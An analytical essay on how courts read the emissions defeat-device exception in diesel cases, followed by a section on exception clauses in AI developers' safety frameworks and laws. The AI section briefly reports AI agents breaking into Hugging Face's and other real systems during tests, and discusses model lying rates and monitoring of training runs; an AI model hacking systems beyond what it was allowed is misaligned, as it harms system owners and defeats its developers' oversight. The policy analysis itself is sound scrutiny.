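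Dutch owners have mainly used collective civil actions. In July 2021 the Amsterdam district court held that buyers of Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Škoda diesels were entitled to compensation. Consumentenbond, a consumer association, and the foundation Stichting Car Claim saw the EU rulings of July 2022 as a great help in their other actions, against Mercedes, Renault, Dacia, Peugeot, Citroën, DS and Opel (*Meer sjoemelsoftware autofabrikanten illegaal*, 2022). They invited owners of diesels from 2009 to 2019 to join by entering a number plate on a website. In July 2025 the Amsterdam court ruled that diesels from Opel, Peugeot, Citroën and DS also contained prohibited software. Collective actions suit losses of one or two thousand euros per owner better than separate lawsuits do, because the owners share the cost of analysing the software and testing the cars.

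## The English High Court reads the same exception differently, 2025 to 2026

About 1.6 million diesel owners have brought claims against sixteen manufacturers in the English High Court. The judges managing the litigation chose the claims against Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan as test cases. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Cockerill heard evidence and argument on 20 sample cars from these companies and about 40 alleged defeat devices. Her rulings on the law bind all the parties, including the manufacturers outside the test cases.

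She gave judgment on 10 July 2026 and rejected most of the allegations. She read Article 3(10) to require that a defeat device sense the official test, or conditions at its edge, and that its purpose be to make the emission controls work better there than on the road. On that reading, an ordinary thermal window is not a defeat device, so its maker does not need the engine-protection exception and no court has to ask whether the engine needed protecting.

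The owners argued that emission controls must work on the road more or less as they do in the test, at any temperature from −15 to 40 °C. Software that cut EGR by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment at −10 °C would then be unlawful unless an exception applied. Cockerill thought nearly every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel would fail this standard. She also thought some carmakers' arguments came close to giving them "carte blanche" as long as the car passed the test.

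### Which European rulings counted in England

Under the UK's Brexit legislation, the High Court must follow decisions that the Court of Justice of the European Union made before the end of 2020. It may take later decisions into account but is not bound by them. *CLCV and Others*, the ruling on Volkswagen's test recognition, came on 17 December 2020, two weeks before the cut-off, but *GSMB Invest*, the ruling on thermal windows, did not come until July 2022.

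Cockerill accepted that *CLCV* required her to read the exception strictly, without adding to it or letting it cover foreseeable effects of normal use such as clogging and ageing. She thought *CLCV* settled much less about the definition of a defeat device. The Paris court had asked only about a device that detects the approval procedure, so the answer did not show whether the ban covers anything else.

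The owners wanted the judge to follow the 2022 rulings as well. They relied on *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a data protection case in which the Court of Appeal said that departing from the EU court's approach to the same legislation "would call for sufficiently compelling legal reasons". They warned that Britain would otherwise become an isolated "defeat device Brexit Island".

Cockerill did not accept that *Farley* had laid down a general test, because Parliament had said only that courts "may" have regard to later rulings. But she accepted that she needed some reason to depart from them, because the EU still applied the same words and British type approval could rest on EU documents. She also said she would almost always follow a later ruling that was a logical consequence of a binding earlier one.

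She said *GSMB Invest* did not persuade her because the EU judges had considered a single Volkswagen engine on limited facts, whereas she had weeks of expert evidence on several companies' engines. That is a good reason for caution about particular temperatures but a weaker one for a different definition, because the meaning of a regulation does not normally depend on how many engines a court has studied.

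Cockerill next criticised the EU judges' use of Article 3(9) to support their view that the emission limits apply well below 15 °C. She was right that the article's heating condition does not concern EGR. But she also thought the Klagenfurt court had told the EU judges that diesels must pass the emissions test at −7 °C, whereas the sentence she quotes describes only the heating condition, which did apply to diesels. In any case, the EU judges' conclusion did not depend on the article.

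She also objected that the EU judges had treated it as undisputed that temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres are normal. The carmakers in her court disputed this. The dispute makes little difference for temperature, since Cockerill herself treated anything from 3 to 30 °C as normal, but it matters more for altitude, because she put the limit at about 600 metres.

Her best point is that the EU judges wrote as if the emission limits also applied in the cold, when everyone in her court agreed that they applied only in the official test. But Article 3(10) defines a defeat device by whether it makes the emission controls less effective, which it can do whether or not the car exceeds a limit. So the EU judges could have corrected the mistake and still found that the Caddy's window was a defeat device.

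Another argument is that *GSMB Invest* does follow from *CLCV*, in which case Cockerill's own rule favoured following it. In *CLCV* the judges said that carmakers must limit emissions effectively in normal use, and in 2022 they applied that duty to cold air. Cockerill thought they had gone further than *CLCV* by applying the limits outside the test. Part of their reasoning did go further, but the duty they started from comes from *CLCV*, which is binding.

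### Why a defeat device has to sense the test

The parties offered Cockerill several definitions of a defeat device. The owners said any adjustment that weakens NOx control in normal driving, compared with the test settings, is a defeat device. Mercedes said the ban covers only devices that recognise the test. Ford had initially said it also covers "boundary devices", which respond to conditions just around the test. Renault wanted courts to judge effectiveness across all pollutants, so that a rise in NOx could be set against a fall in soot or carbon dioxide.

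Cockerill rejected Renault's proposal, which would have been the most generous to carmakers. The regulation limits each pollutant separately. With so many factors to balance, a company could also defend almost any choice as reasonable. The owners' barrister called it "an unpoliceable test". There was also no evidence that Renault had weighed the pollutants this way when it designed the cars.

The judge adopted Mercedes' definition with Ford's addition, because otherwise a carmaker could avoid the ban by making its software react to slightly wider conditions than those of the test.

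She began with the wording, which defines a defeat device as one that "senses" something "for the purpose of" changing the emission controls, and reduces their effectiveness in normal use. She concluded that this reduction could only be relative to the test, so the device must sense the difference between test and road and act on it. She found some support in the Danish, Dutch and Romanian versions, which use words close to "manipulation", although other versions use more neutral terms.

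This reading is hard to reconcile with the text. The purpose in Article 3(10) is "activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating" part of the emission controls. Software that reads the air temperature in order to reduce EGR has that purpose, whatever its designers thought about the test. Even if the test is the right comparison for deciding whether control has weakened, it does not follow that the software must detect the test.

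Cockerill put more weight on whether anyone could apply the owners' definition. EGR changes all the time, even during the test. In one sample Mercedes the rate varied from zero to about 45 per cent in a single run, so there is no single "test rate" to compare with the rate on the road. The carmakers suggested other comparisons, such as whether the car would still pass the test with the device disabled, but she found problems with all of them. She concluded that legislators were unlikely to have intended a rule that needed experts in software, engineering and climate to apply it. Since a breach could also lead to criminal penalties, carmakers had to be able to tell what was forbidden.

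The difficulty is real for a brief or tiny adjustment, but much smaller for a car that runs without EGR on a winter morning. Cockerill also worked through the devices assuming the wider definition was right, and reached a conclusion for each company's cars. This suggests that applying it is laborious but possible.

Her third reason was the regulation's history. In the recitals, the legislators balanced cleaner air against cost and fuel economy and expected tests to become stricter over time. She reasoned that it would be odd for the first stage to demand more of a car than the later road test did. If the owners were right, even a car that met the later road limits could contain a prohibited device. She admitted that combining a narrow ban with an undemanding test looks unattractive, but thought this mattered less because everyone expected the test to improve. Her answer is little help with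 the cars in this litigation, whose makers obtained approval before the test improved.

She also relied on Regulation 2024/1257, which replaces the 2007 rules and bans "manipulation devices" that make a car appear compliant when tested. But a passage she quotes from the same legislation calls for a broad interpretation in line with the EU court's case law on defeat devices. By 2024 that case law included *GSMB Invest*, so the passage supports the owners' case at least as much as the carmakers'.

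The most serious objection to Cockerill's definition is that it leaves the engine-protection exception almost nothing to cover. In *CLCV*, which binds her, the EU judges held that a device cannot qualify for the exception if it systematically improves emission control during approval tests in order to pass them. Her definition makes every defeat device a device of roughly that kind. Cockerill recognised the problem and answered that the exception may be "very narrow indeed" but still exists, for example where a device under the later and wider road tests prevents combustion from failing. It seems unlikely, though, that the legislators wrote an exception with so few uses in mind. The wider definition gives it an obvious purpose, to excuse the adjustments that engines really need in cold or thin air.

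### How near the test a threshold may be

In Cockerill's account, a boundary device is one that the company has set close to the limits of the test, with no good reason for it to start there. She did not treat closeness alone as enough, because engineers normally begin with the test conditions and work outwards.

Nissan's Euro 5 sample car shows how much the second mark matters. According to the owners' summary, the car reduced EGR whenever the intake air was below 17 °C, which is three degrees below the lowest temperature allowed in the official test. Renault's Euro 5 car had the same lower threshold. Neither company had an unlawful device under Cockerill's main ruling.

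Under *GSMB Invest*, a carmaker with a window like this has to prove that its engine needs it. Cockerill also put the burden of proving the exception on carmakers, but under her definition the court considers whether there was a good reason earlier, while the owner is still trying to prove that there is a defeat device. A carmaker may therefore never need the exception, under which *CLCV* would stop it from relying on clogging. An engineering reason too weak to satisfy the exception could still help show that the company was not trying to beat the test.

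Cockerill treated "optimisation" in a similar way. Ford compared it to a job applicant giving the strongest possible answer. She agreed that a company may tune a car to do especially well in the test if it knows in advance that the car would pass anyway. She was less sure about a company that never considered whether the car would pass without special settings, discussed how those settings would secure a pass, and learned only from later tests that it had not needed them. The same software could then be lawful or unlawful depending on what the company knew and intended when designing it.

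Owners have to find evidence of this in the carmakers' files. Mercedes called no factual witnesses, and the owners asked Cockerill to infer from this, among other things, that the company had cut EGR outside the test mainly to save fuel. She refused to draw such broad inferences but left room for specific ones. English owners are still better placed than the German buyers who had to prove what a company's staff knew, because the carmakers had to disclose documents and provide their software settings. ClientEarth, the group that commissioned the 2025 estimate of deaths from excess NOx, and Mums for Lungs, a British clean-air campaign, applied for access to the parties' written cases before the trial. The court made those cases and the witness statements public in full, but kept some engineering documents confidential.

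### Normal driving between 3 and 30 °C

Cockerill also decided what "normal" driving would mean if the wider definition were correct. She rejected the carmakers' argument that only British conditions counted, because the type approvals were valid across the EU and British drivers could take their cars there. But she read the words as covering conditions that drivers commonly or regularly meet, whereas the owners wanted to include all but extreme conditions.

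After several days of evidence on climate and driving habits, she settled on temperatures from 3 to 30 °C and altitudes up to about 600 metres. For engine speed and torque she accepted a limit at the 95th percentile, which leaves out the hardest driving. The temperature range matches the first, transitional range for moderate conditions in the EU's road test. She thought the 2007 regulation was unlikely to have covered more than the road test that followed it.

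The lower limit is open to challenge on her own evidence. She cited figures from the European carmakers' association that 97 per cent of EU driving takes place between 0 and 30 °C, which would support a limit of zero just as well. About 70 per cent of people in the EU, and almost 60 per cent in the UK, live where temperatures fall below freezing on more than 35 days a year. These figures include days when it freezes only at night, so they overstate how often people drive in frost. Still, drivers in most of Europe would regard frost as a regular part of winter.

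The companies' own documents used wider temperature ranges. From 2011 Mercedes told contractors to allow for −7 to 40 °C, and in 2016 Ford set −10 to 38 °C as the minimum range of "normal" operation. Cockerill considered these ranges irrelevant to what the law meant, since the companies were also planning for other rules and stricter limits. That is fair as legal interpretation, but the documents suggest that engineers could work with a wider range.

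The bell curve needed for the EU court's "most of the year" test can also be used to estimate how many hours fall below the lower limit of 3 °C. With an average of 10.4 °C and a spread of 8 °C, about 18 per cent of hours in Germany in 2018 were colder than that. The share was 23 per cent in Poland in 2017 and 9 per cent in France in 2018. Even on the wider definition, a carmaker could weaken its emission controls during those hours without needing an exception.

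The next table applies the range to the seven Euro 5 sample cars not made by Mercedes. The owners listed the intake temperatures at which each car started to reduce EGR and then switched it off. They accepted that outdoor air is generally about 5 °C colder than intake air, so the table subtracts 5 °C from their figures. The codes are the court's labels for the cars.

| Car | EGR reduced below (outdoors) | EGR off below (outdoors) | Reduction starts in the normal range? |
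|---|---|---|---|
| Ford FC1 | 0 °C | Under −15 °C | No |
| Ford FC5 | 10 °C | −10 °C | Yes |
| Ford FD3 | 13 °C | 0 °C | Yes |
| Peugeot-Citroën PCDC6 | 0 °C | −15 °C | No |
| Peugeot-Citroën PCDD4 | 0 °C | −15 °C | No |
| Nissan NC1 | 12 °C | 0 to 2 °C | Yes |
| Renault RC3 | 12 °C | −35 to −33 °C | Yes |

Peugeot-Citroën had told the French panel in 2016 that it used EGR far below freezing, and these figures broadly agree, though its cars did so at a reduced rate. Companies whose windows closed at higher temperatures would have had to defend them under the wider definition if the owners could first prove that reducing EGR made NOx control less effective. Proving this was difficult, partly because the road tests took place in spring, at average temperatures between about 11 and 13 °C. Some laboratory runs in air between −5 and 5 °C supplied part of the missing cold-weather evidence.

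### The exception itself

Cockerill's definition makes the exception much less important, but she also interpreted it, and she agreed with the EU judges on more points than her treatment of *GSMB Invest* might suggest.

| Question | EU court, 2020 to 2022 | Cockerill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove that the exception applies? | The device is allowed only if the need is "established", which points to the carmaker | The carmaker |
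| Does clogging or ageing justify a device? | No | No, because *CLCV* is binding |
| What kind of risk to the engine counts? | An immediate one that creates a specific hazard on the road | The same |
| Is a safety risk enough without engine damage? | No | Yes, including danger to other road users |
| Must the carmaker use better technology? | Yes, if another technical solution would have avoided the risk | Not the alternatives the owners proposed for Euro 5 cars |

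Ford had proposed a compromise on the burden of proof, under which a carmaker would first present a plausible case and the owners would then have to rebut it. Cockerill held that the carmaker carries the burden throughout. This is the better view on either definition, since the carmaker knows why it chose the setting.

Both courts also require an immediate danger. According to the High Court's press summary, a risk of engine damage must be immediate and create a specific hazard during driving. The industry's argument that slow fouling can cause damage would therefore also fail in England if a court ever had to consider it.

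The courts disagree about how to read the "and" between engine protection and safe operation. Cockerill treated safety as a separate ground, which can include the safety of other road users. The EU judges' reading fits the word better, but hers makes better practical sense, because a sudden loss of power on a motorway is dangerous even if the engine is undamaged.

Her reading also makes it less important whether the EGR valve belongs to the engine. The EU judges said in 2022 that it does not, so a carmaker could not justify a device by the need to protect the valve alone. But if safety is a separate ground, a valve that jams and stalls the car in traffic is a danger whether or not it is part of the engine. If the harm is merely expensive, the carmaker's defence fails anyway, because there is no hazard on the road.

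The bar on devices that operate for most of the year also comes from the 2022 rulings and did not bind an English court. The EU judges inferred it to stop the exception from applying more often than the ban. If the ban covers only devices that sense the test, there is little risk of that. The bar has a purpose under the wider definition, but the requirement of an immediate danger is a firmer basis for keeping the exception narrow, because it does not vary with a country's average temperature.

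The word "need" is harder to interpret. The carmakers said the owners' demands would oblige them to build a "dream car" with every technology available anywhere in the world, regardless of size or price. According to Constable, the High Court judge who has since dealt with the timetable, Cockerill concluded that carmakers did not have to use a range of alternative technologies that the owners had identified for Euro 5 cars. She has the stronger argument against a standard that no ordinary car could meet, but the EU judges read the word itself more convincingly, because a company does not need a device if a practical alternative would have removed the danger. A court could ask what comparable manufacturers were already using when the car was designed. Renault and Nissan, for example, fitted their Euro 5 sample cars with a second EGR circuit that took cleaner gas from after the particulate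 filter.

### The two unlawful strategies

Cockerill found two prohibited defeat devices, one in a Mercedes and one in Peugeot-Citroën's Euro 5 cars. Neither is a thermal window of the kind carmakers defended in 2016.

The Mercedes device controlled the engine's cooling. Normally, a wax thermostat keeps coolant out of the radiator until the coolant reaches 95 °C and melts the wax. The Mercedes software could start the cooling earlier, which the owners said lowered NOx and delayed the point at which the car reduced EGR. It worked only within certain ranges of air and oil temperature and air pressure, and a timer limited how long it ran. At the temperatures of the official test, that limit was slightly longer than the test.

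Constable summarises Cockerill's reasons for finding the device unlawful: the way it worked, the lack of a credible explanation from Mercedes' engineering expert, the small number of documents and the KBA's findings. Cockerill classed it as a boundary device. Mercedes removed it with an update in December 2015.

Switching the device off made no material difference to NOx in the official test. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires the device to make the controls work better in the test. But Cockerill's wording refers to the device's purpose, so a company may be liable for a device meant to help the car in the test even if it did not measurably do so.

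Peugeot-Citroën's split injection strategy divided the main injection of fuel into two. The software used it only when seven conditions were met together, which coincided with the fastest and most demanding part of the official test, and a timer limited how long it could run. In the road tests it ran for one second across all the cars. Cockerill accepted that its main purpose was to reduce combustion noise and soot, but held that it was a defeat device because the way it worked gave its best results in the test and it hardly ever ran on the road.

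This finding shows that a genuine engineering purpose is not always a defence under her definition. It also raises a question about thermal windows, because a window that covers the test temperatures and ends just outside them also controls emissions best in the test. But split injection almost never appeared in ordinary driving, while a window gives full EGR on any road when the air is mild enough.

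### What the owners can still claim

The High Court held that owners of cars with one of these two devices can sue the manufacturer for breaching the emissions regulation, a conclusion similar to the EU court's 2023 ruling for German buyers. The owners did not establish that a breach of the regulation automatically breaches the sales contract as well, and any contract claim will need further evidence.

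A wider definition would have changed the result considerably. Most allegations would still have failed, because the devices worked only outside normal driving conditions, because the owners had not proved that the devices made emission control less effective, or for other legal reasons. But on that definition Constable lists one unlawful device out of ten for Mercedes, three out of six for Peugeot-Citroën, and four out of eight each for Renault and Nissan. According to the court's press summary, every lead carmaker's cars would have contained at least one, including those of Ford, for which Constable gives no figure. By the owners' count, 12 of the 20 sample cars would have been affected.

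If the Court of Appeal preferred the EU court's definition, the owners could use these findings to pursue a much larger case without a new trial of every device. They could also challenge the 3 °C limit, which protected windows that closed only in colder air.

The owners decided to seek permission to appeal and asked the High Court to postpone the trial on damages, which was due to begin on 26 October 2026. Ford, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën supported a postponement, while Mercedes and Renault did not. On 7 August, Constable postponed the trial for every company except Mercedes. The Mercedes trial would be narrower because he had found only one prohibited device in the company's sample cars.

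The main dispute over damages concerns the cars' value. The owners say that a car with a prohibited device was worth far less on the day they acquired it. They expected the carmakers to answer that updates removed the devices, that the owners had the use of their cars and that the cars were worth no less.

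## Exception clauses in AI safety commitments, 2024 to 2026

The diesel exception was part of a law that carmakers had to follow. AI developers write most of their safety commitments themselves, including the exceptions, and recent American state laws mainly require them to publish these commitments and follow them.

### Safety frameworks and the laws built on them

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on the dangers of its most capable AI models. It lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they require, such as filtering what users can get from the model and protecting its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft. The research group METR proposed such policies in 2023, and twelve companies had published one by 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of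 Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the main developers promised governments that they would adopt and follow frameworks with risk thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The companies set these thresholds themselves, and they could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

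The main frameworks have changed since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test, and OpenAI had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the framework's highest level for cyberattack capability.

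California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks such promises. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which has a chapter on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

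Companies can limit what these laws enforce by choosing which document to submit. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for it. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says applies the relevant parts of its approach to specific regulatory obligations. A company can therefore relax its more detailed voluntary policy without necessarily breaking the one it wrote for regulators.

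President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It includes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no list of exceptions, but its main promises depend on what a company intends. The companies are to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The companies also decide how to measure success, because the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

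### The main clauses

These texts contain five types of exception. Some release a company from a commitment when a competitor goes ahead. Others let it rely on tests of a similar earlier model, exempt internal or research use, let it withhold information, or let it change the commitment itself. The table lists the clauses with the clearest terms.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Announcement | Evidence owed | End |
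|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitor:** Anthropic stops delaying a model | It no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic | No separate notice | None specified for the loss of its lead | None stated |
| **Competitor:** Anthropic proceeds although AI risk across the industry is high | Its own models add relatively little risk | CEO and safety officer, plus the board and a trust if this argument plays a major role | In a Risk Report | Comparison with rivals, benefits, and efforts to promote regulation | None stated |
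| **Competitor:** OpenAI lowers its safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Yes | Confirmation of the rival's release, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | None stated |
| **Earlier tests:** Anthropic releases a model without a new risk analysis | The model is not "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | Anthropic | No separate notice | None at release under this policy | Next Risk Report |
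| **Earlier tests:** EU code | The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a tested one | The developer, subject to the EU's AI Office | To the AI Office | Benchmark results and a comparison of the two models | If the earlier model stops being a valid reference |
| **Internal use:** Anthropic leaves an internal model out of its reports | The model does not pose significantly more risk than those already analysed | Anthropic | No | None | When Anthropic decides that the risk is significantly higher |
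| **Research:** EU AI Act | Research, testing or development before a model goes on the market | The developer, subject to regulators | No | None | When the model goes on the market |
| **Secrecy:** Anthropic redacts a Risk Report | Legal duties, trade secrets, public safety, privacy or another reason | Anthropic | Yes, for each redaction | A brief justification where possible | None stated |
| **Secrecy:** SB 53 | Trade secrets, security, public safety or legal duties | The developer | Yes | The nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows | None, but the developer keeps the full text for five years |
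| **Amendment:** Anthropic | Any reason | The board, after consulting the trust | By the date the change takes effect | A list of changes | Next amendment |
| **Amendment:** SB 53 | A material change to the framework | The developer | Within 30 days | A published justification | Next amendment |

The trust is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

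### When a competitor goes ahead

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The default was to stop, but a footnote made an exception, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

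Version 3 changed the default in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following ... unilaterally". An appendix lists the two cases in which it still promises to delay. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

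In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment until it can. In the second case, Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.

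These cases leave a large gap between them. Anthropic has not promised to delay if one competitor is close and careless, or if it can't tell how close or how careful its competitors are. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a case applies. Since both cases require strong evidence, uncertainty leaves Anthropic free to continue. The policy could instead have required delay unless the company had clear evidence of a careless rival close behind.

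In the first case, the duty to delay is also easier to end than to trigger. Anthropic needs clear evidence that it is alone in the lead before the duty applies, but the duty ends as soon as "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

A third provision applies when a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise to delay.

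The definition of "highly capable" determines when any promise to delay can apply. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has reached, or should soon reach, twice its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms together give a ninefold gain each year, so doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

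In July 2026 Anthropic ruled out treating this second test as met when AI tools are speeding up research dramatically but overall progress is steady or slowing. For example, if progress without AI tools would have slowed to a threefold gain per year and the tools keep it at ninefold, AI has doubled the rate of progress (3 × 3 = 9), but the overall rate has not changed and the test is not met. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of a runaway acceleration, and steady progress is not a sign of one. But a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and the promises to delay would not apply unless AI could also replace its staff.

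Outside these cases, Anthropic can justify going ahead with what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models already create. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. The report must also state when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. These duties make it harder to use the argument unnoticed, but they do not limit how much risk the company may accept.

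OpenAI's clause is narrower. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A careless rival that is getting close but has not released such a model does not trigger the clause, whereas under Anthropic's policy such a rival can be enough to end a delay.

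The condition on overall risk may restrain OpenAI less than it seems. Once a dangerous model is available without safeguards, a second may add little risk, so the first such release makes the next easier to justify. The condition is stricter if OpenAI's model is more capable, cheaper or more widely used, because its model could then help people whom the first did not.

Meta put a similar comparison into the threshold itself. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already gave the same help, Meta's would not count as critical, so the company would not need an exception.

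### Relying on an earlier model's tests

Developers update their models often, and a full set of safety tests takes weeks of specialist work. Google's framework therefore calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google decides what is material, and Gallagher disputes how it applied this standard to a February 2026 update of its Gemini model.

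Anthropic's policy requires an immediate risk analysis when the company publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. Because the comparison is with analysed models rather than the last release, the company can't reach a much stronger public model through many small steps without triggering an analysis. A Risk Report every three to six months also covers every public model as of a set date. But the policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number, so the size of the permitted step is uncertain.

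The EU code sets more conditions. A developer can skip some work, including tests by independent outside evaluators, if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences that would foreseeably raise the risk. A regulator can check benchmark scores more easily than a company's judgement that an improvement is not material, although quick benchmarks may miss the capability that matters.

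xAI tied one of its rules to a number from the start. Its framework of August 2025 barred the deployment of a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Even so, xAI later argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### Internal and research use

Companies use new models themselves before they sell them, often for months and often to build the next model. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model only if the company decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from misalignment (the AI acting against its developers' intentions) or from automated research. A model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that a model poses such a risk.

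An internal model that is much better at helping design weapons would not by itself trigger a report. That is defensible as long as only trusted staff can use the model and nobody steals it, but it means the public learns about the capability only when Anthropic releases the model or chooses to discuss it.

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. "High" models need adequate safeguards before deployment, and "Critical" models also need them during development. The framework therefore focuses on release for models below the Critical level.

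The EU AI Act excludes models that a developer builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The argument for these exemptions is that a university or start-up should not have to deal with a regulator over an experiment that never reaches the public. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

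The incidents of summer 2026 show that a model can do harm before it is sold. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic then reported that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave these growing risks as a reason for stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI now requires new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing they need, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The White House accord also covers both training and deployment.

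### Withholding information

Developers have good reason to keep parts of a safety report secret, because an attacker could use details of how a model might help build a weapon or how its filters work. The clauses usually cover commercial secrets too, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason explains a particular omission.

Anthropic's reasons for redaction "include but are not limited to" legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose the existence of each redaction. It aims to explain each one briefly, but warns that many explanations will be "very high-level".

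Employees are one check on this. At least 200 must receive the full Risk Report, and the rest of the regular staff receive a minimally redacted version. Before July 2026, all regular staff received the full version. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

Outside review is the other check, but it is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Redactions are significant if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the company's conclusions. The safety officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust decides whether redactions are significant, and the trust can also request a review at any time. In a compulsory review, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they publish their findings, including their view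 of the redactions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, shows how such access can work. METR examined that section of the August report using a private version and other confidential data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's text, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any conclusion depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had less evidence for disagreeing with Anthropic.

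SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing protected information. It also has to keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later compare the stated reason with the removed text. Signatories of the EU code give the AI Office their full framework and may publish a shortened version.

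Google's commitments on disclosure leave more to its discretion. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* promises to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it would "aim to" tell the appropriate authorities where this would help to develop safe AI. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis of the latest version, credits the update with stronger security standards but considers its new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement.

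Under the White House accord, the internal teams and outside auditors report to a committee of the company's board. None of the four layers of control includes a report to the public.

### Changing the text

A policy's other clauses matter less if the company can rewrite them. Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

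Some of these changes tightened the policy, such as the trust's new power, added in April 2026, to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. Others loosened it, most obviously the removal of the general promise to stop. Some are hard to classify, because a threshold that better matches the danger can also be one that fewer models cross. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August list new definitions of the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, both adopted since the previous report, so the company was measuring its models against thresholds it had recently redefined.

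In an earlier case, in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, according to its own log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that the short deadline had led to rushed and poorer tests, which is plausible. But a longer deadline is also easier to meet, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a company is correcting a badly drafted rule or relaxing one that it found inconvenient.

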